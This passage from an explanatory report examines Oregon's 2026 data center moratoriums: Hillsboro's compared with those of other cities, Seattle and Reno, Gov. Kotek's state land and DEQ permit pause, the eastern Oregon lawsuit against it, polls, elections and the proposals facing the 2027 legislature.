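The two cities had similar reasons. Hood River's code had no rules for data centers either, and council member Doug Stepina wanted a pause until the city finished updating it. But nobody had applied to build a data center there. According to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*, a standard data center needs about 40 acres, and no commercial or industrial parcel in Hood River could hold one. Council member Anna Cavaleri voted to have staff draft the moratorium but called it "a solution looking for a problem". (Hillsboro's smallest data center site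 covers 3.5 acres, so a small one might have fit.)

Hood River's moratorium also had problems under state law. It was to last 248 days, more than twice the 120 days allowed before an extension. The council asked staff for a draft on April 13, only two weeks before the vote, according to Columbia Gorge News. The city therefore missed the deadline for giving the state 45 days' notice, unless it had sent the notice by mid-March. A developer would probably have had a good case on appeal, but none had a reason to appeal.

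Hood River's city council renewed its data center moratorium in November. Walker described that moratorium as largely symbolic in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*. Hillsboro's seems to have been the first in Oregon with much practical effect, since the city had possible data center sites where nobody had yet applied for a permit.

### What did other Oregon cities and counties do?

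Woodburn followed Hillsboro's legal route most closely. Its council voted unanimously on September 14 for a 120-day moratorium, which would end on January 12, 2027, unless extended. According to the City of Woodburn's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the city had no data center applications pending. Verrus, a California company, had looked at Woodburn but told OPB it had no near-term plans to build there.

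Woodburn notified the state on July 31, 45 days before the vote, and told the public it had done so. No company applied in that time. This is only weak evidence that Hillsboro could have safely given more than a day's notice, because Hillsboro had far more companies with sites ready and had just seen a rush for tax breaks.

Woodburn was also more worried about water. City manager Scott Derickson said that a single data center could need more water than the city could supply, whereas all of Hillsboro's data centers together use less than 2% of that city's water. If Derickson is right, Woodburn would find it easier than Hillsboro to show that a new data center could cause harm.

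In Salem, the state capital, the argument was about a particular project, a $5 billion data center that California developers planned to build partly on 32 acres of state land. Residents learned of the plan in late July. Gov. Kotek canceled the land sale on July 30, but it was unclear whether that would stop the project, according to *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (Dake, 2026). By September 15, Salem had passed a temporary ban, according to OPB. Daily Tidings listed Salem and Woodburn as having only started the process, but its article probably came out before either city voted.

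Clackamas County, southeast of Portland, had also started the process of considering a moratorium. Bartholomew (2026) reported in *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* that a county commissioner running for re-election had said the county "can and should" have data centers, then changed her position a month later after hearing from residents.

Other governments near Hillsboro decided they didn't need a formal moratorium. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a data center ban, and Tigard told its staff to stop working on the matter. In September, Washington County's commissioners agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging residents' concerns. The county controls land use only outside city limits, where just eight parcels were zoned to allow a data center, and all eight already had buildings.

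The commissioners called this a "de facto moratorium", but the county would still have to approve any application that met its code. The obstacle for developers is the shortage of land. The owner of one of those eight parcels could still apply to replace an old building with a data center.

### How do Seattle and Reno compare?

Seattle and Reno, Nevada, could do things that Hillsboro could not because they operate under other states' laws. Seattle's council passed its moratorium as an emergency measure that took effect immediately, with a public hearing due within 60 days, according to the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Oregon requires the hearing first. Seattle therefore did not need to schedule a vote at a day's notice to prevent a rush of applications. It had reason to fear one, though, because four companies had approached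 the city's electric utility about five data centers that could draw up to 369 megawatts in total.

Reno began with a 30-day data center moratorium in May. On June 1, its council voted 6–1 to extend it until August 31, 2027, or until the city adopts data center rules, according to *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium, promises effort is not political* (Solis, 2026). Devon Reese, the council member who proposed the extension, was running for mayor and had previously opposed a citywide moratorium, so some colleagues and residents suspected that the proposal was a campaign tactic.

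| City | Initial length | Size threshold | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood River | About 8 months | None reported | December 31, 2026, before the renewal |
| Hillsboro | 120 days | Any size, if it is a primary use of the site | November 24, 2026, unless the council extended it by up to six months |
| Woodburn | 120 days | None reported | January 12, 2027, unless the council extends it by up to six months |
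| Seattle | Six months, or up to a year with a work plan, under Washington state law | More than 20 megavolt-amperes | At the end of its term, unless the council extends it by six months |
| Reno | 15 months, after a 30-day pause | None reported | August 31, 2027, or when the city adopts new rules |

Seattle's threshold of roughly 20 megawatts applies to the data center itself, while Hillsboro's 20-megawatt limit only helps determine whether a data center is a minor part of a larger site. Seattle would therefore accept an application for a 5-megawatt colocation building on its own lot, and Hillsboro would refuse it. Seattle council member Eddie Lin said the city wanted to protect smaller colocation facilities that serve hospitals, universities and 911 call centers. Hillsboro has no such exemption, although colocation is its most common type of data center.

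Reno's pause can last much longer than Hillsboro's without another vote, but it ends automatically once the city has new rules. Council member Meghan Ebert had pushed to tie the pause to the new rules so that it would not expire before the city acted. Hillsboro's council has to justify each extension in writing, which gives developers more protection, but its moratorium did not end when the council approved new zoning rules in October.

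### What does the state permit pause stop?

Kotek came to the permit pause gradually. In August, she backed local moratoriums but said the state lacked the authority to impose one statewide, according to the Oregon Governor's Office. On September 8, she paused work on requests to use or buy state land for data centers through July 1, 2027, according to the office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she said, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026).

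The land pause had little immediate effect because no state agency was considering a data center on state property. A month later, Kotek also acted to limit data centers on private land. In an October 9 letter, she directed Leah Feldon, who runs the state Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the letter also covers cities and counties that want to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers.

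Kotek wrote that the pause would give her time to study her advisory committee's recommendations and allow for new laws in 2027. She did not announce the pause publicly. Oregon Rural Action, an environmental and social justice group in eastern Oregon, shared the letter on October 13, the day of her last debate with Republican challenger Christine Drazan. Drazan had repeatedly attacked her for supporting data center tax breaks.

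DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow said that during the pause, staff keep working on a draft permit until it is ready for public comment and then stop, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026). A company can therefore get most of the technical review done during the pause and may not lose the full nine months.

Hillsboro's moratorium applies to the city's approval to use a site for a data center, while the state's pause applies to DEQ permits for what the data center may release into the air and water. Most large projects need both. Kotek acted by letter, but Hillsboro had to notify the state, write findings and hold a hearing, even though its pause was much shorter and covered only one city.

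### Does it affect projects in Hillsboro?

Data centers with many diesel generators need a state air permit, according to Oregon DEQ (2026). Water permits matter less in Hillsboro, where wastewater goes to the local sewer utility.

| Project in Hillsboro | Does the city's moratorium stop it? | Does the state permit pause stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large data center with no applications filed | Yes | Yes |
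| Large data center that applied to the city before the July vote but has no air permit | No | Yes, once the draft permit is ready for public comment |
| Data center with both approvals | No | No |
| Replacement servers in an existing building | Probably not | No |
| Small stand-alone data center that needs no air or water permit | Yes | No |
| Large grid battery with no application filed | Yes | No |

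The second row matters most because it could include some of the seven sites that were under construction or in permitting in July. Any of those sites that still lacked an air permit in October would have to wait for the state. Nobody appears to have published the number of such sites or named a Hillsboro project that the pause has delayed.

The state's permit pause would continue even if the city's moratorium expired. A company could then file a land use application in Hillsboro and lock in the October zoning rules, but might not be able to start building until the state resumed issuing permits.

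### Eastern Oregon's case against the pause

The best-known project at risk is Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center in Boardman, on the Columbia River in Morrow County. The project's air permit was under review when Kotek sent her letter, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). Amazon Web Services vice president Shannon Kellogg said the pause would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, and complained that Kotek had not consulted the workers, businesses and towns affected.

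On October 20 the city council of Umatilla, a small town with several Amazon data centers nearby, declared an emergency because of "the threat of widespread financial loss". Council members hoped the declaration, which did not lift the pause, would persuade Kotek to reverse her decision, rally other data center towns or prepare the way for a lawsuit. City manager Dave Stockdale wrote that Umatilla should not have to "wait until investments are abandoned, jobs are lost, or essential services are compromised", OPB reported.

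Umatilla estimated that it would lose $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in improvements to its water system. If the projects resume in July, nine months of lost payments would come to about $1.9 million, and the water improvements would be late. If the companies build in another state, Umatilla would lose the payments every year. The city's case therefore depends heavily on whether a nine-month delay would make the companies leave, which is hard for outsiders to know.

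Umatilla County joined the city on November 11 in asking a circuit court to make DEQ process the permits again. In their petition, the county and city say that more than $1.2 billion in private investment under negotiation is at stake. That figure is the value of what companies might build, so the public revenue would be much smaller, especially since large data centers in the area can receive property tax breaks for 15 years.

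The city and county argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of DEQ's rules, so the agency still has to judge each application on its merits. They call her order a "categorical suspension". Her office said earlier that she paused the permits "within the agency's administrative authority" because Oregonians expected careful decisions about data centers. DEQ declined to comment on the petition.

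In August, Kotek said the state had no authority to impose a statewide moratorium. That statement could help the petitioners, since OPB described the permit pause as stopping most data center development in Oregon. Her lawyers could reply that a pause on certain permits is narrower than a moratorium, because small data centers and those that already have permits can proceed. The judge may have to decide whether nine months without permits is a scheduling decision by the agency or a change to its rules. No ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026.

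Many local officials also object on principle to the state deciding for them. Morrow County commissioner David Sykes said the choice "should be left to the counties", according to OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). Hillsboro similarly made its own choice, but reached the opposite result by pausing new data centers. A county's choice can, however, affect people elsewhere through the power grid, the air and the state's school budget.

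Eastern Oregon is also divided. Jim Doherty, a Republican and former Morrow County commissioner, traveled to the Capitol to support a crackdown and said "the honeymoon is over". In Umatilla, resident Mary Cahill wondered whether the town relied too much on data center money. Residents also worry about water. In *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium*, Food & Water Watch blames data centers for worsening the nitrate pollution in Morrow County's groundwater, which began with farm fertilizer and industrial wastewater. DEQ reviews wastewater permits partly to protect groundwater, the main water supply for most Oregonians, according to Kucinski (2026).

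Oregon Rural Action used public records requests to show that Umatilla, Umatilla County and seven other local governments had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon. The agreements renew every three years, and a government that ends one must keep quiet for another five. In 2017, Amazon refused to give Hermiston wastewater data unless the city signed one. The agreements make it harder for residents to check what Umatilla gets and gives up, though they don't show that its revenue figures are wrong. Amazon has committed to stop using such agreements.

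### What do the polls show?

About two-thirds of Oregonians support limits on data centers, and support seems to vary little with the question asked. In a statewide poll from August by the polling firm DHM Research, 73% opposed tax breaks for data centers, 71% opposed the data centers and 66% wanted cities to ban their construction. The results were similar across political parties, according to Brannan.

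In a separate poll that OPB commissioned in the fall, nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban. The two polls sampled different groups, and a temporary ban may be more popular than one with no end date, so the results are better evidence that opposition is broad than that it is rising or falling.

Opposition in Oregon is close to the national level. In a Gallup poll earlier in 2026, about 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their area. Of the three poll questions, people who object only to data centers near them are most likely to be counted as opponents on this one. None of these results is specific to Hillsboro, where people have more experience with data centers and more jobs connected to the technology industry.

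### What happened in the November elections?

Candidates who promised to rein in data centers won several Washington County races on November 3. They included Myrna Muñoz, who won the state Senate seat for Hillsboro after defeating Janeen Sollman in the May primary. Muñoz told Brannan that the county had been "sold out to these corporations" and that the winning candidates hoped to work as a team. Sam Diaz, who runs 1000 Friends of Oregon and helps lead the coalition against data centers, said the winners had beaten "some very established candidates".

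Diaz has an interest in presenting the results as a verdict on data centers. The five winners Brannan interviewed also planned to work on the cost of living, which many of them connected to data centers, so it is hard to tell how much each issue affected the vote. Still, the results fit the polls and the May primary.

In the race for governor, Kotek supported a statewide moratorium in September, while Drazan supported local bans. OPB reported that both candidates supported a moratorium by late October, so voters had less of a choice on the issue.

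### What will the 2027 legislature consider?

Opponents of data centers want the legislature to pass a three-year statewide moratorium. Hundreds of people rallied for one at the Capitol on September 8, and Brannan calls the moratorium the main state policy goal of the Washington County winners. Willamette Week (2026) reported that, at the rally, Kotek asked legislators to act in 2027 and said Oregon "cannot be a cheap date for data centers". She has called for a temporary moratorium but does not appear to have endorsed the three-year length.

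A three-year statewide moratorium passed in mid-2027 would last until 2030. Hillsboro could keep its own moratorium in place that long only by repeatedly justifying extensions. A statewide moratorium would also give the state time to study effects that no city can measure alone, such as strain on the regional grid. It would most hurt places like Umatilla, which depend more on new data centers than Hillsboro does.

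Legislators will also have advice from the governor's Data Center Advisory Committee. Kotek asked it in January to recommend a "comprehensive regulatory framework", according to the State of Oregon's *Oregon Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* (2026). Its seven members include Dan Dorran, board chair of Umatilla County, which is one of the governments now suing over the permit pause.

The committee fell behind schedule. In August it was still beginning to draft its recommendations, VanderHart (2026) reported. States Newsroom reported that it was supposed to produce an analysis of data centers' costs and benefits by mid-September and a final report by October. Instead, it released 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions" on September 10 and took public comments until October 24. It submitted its final report to Kotek on December 2, according to the State of Oregon's *Oregon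 Data Center Advisory Committee*. The recommendations do not appear to have received news coverage in the next few days.

The delay weakens the Washington County Chamber of Commerce's case against Hillsboro's moratorium that the city should have waited for the committee to finish. Waiting would have allowed new applications under the old zoning rules for another 128 days, slightly longer than the moratorium's initial term.

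The legislature convenes in January and normally finishes by late June. Without an emergency declaration, a new law can take effect no earlier than the 91st day after the session ends, around late September. Kotek's pauses on permits and state land end in July. Unless she extends them or legislators declare an emergency, companies could have nearly three months to obtain permits before a statewide moratorium begins, about as long as they had to apply for tax breaks after House Bill 4084 passed.
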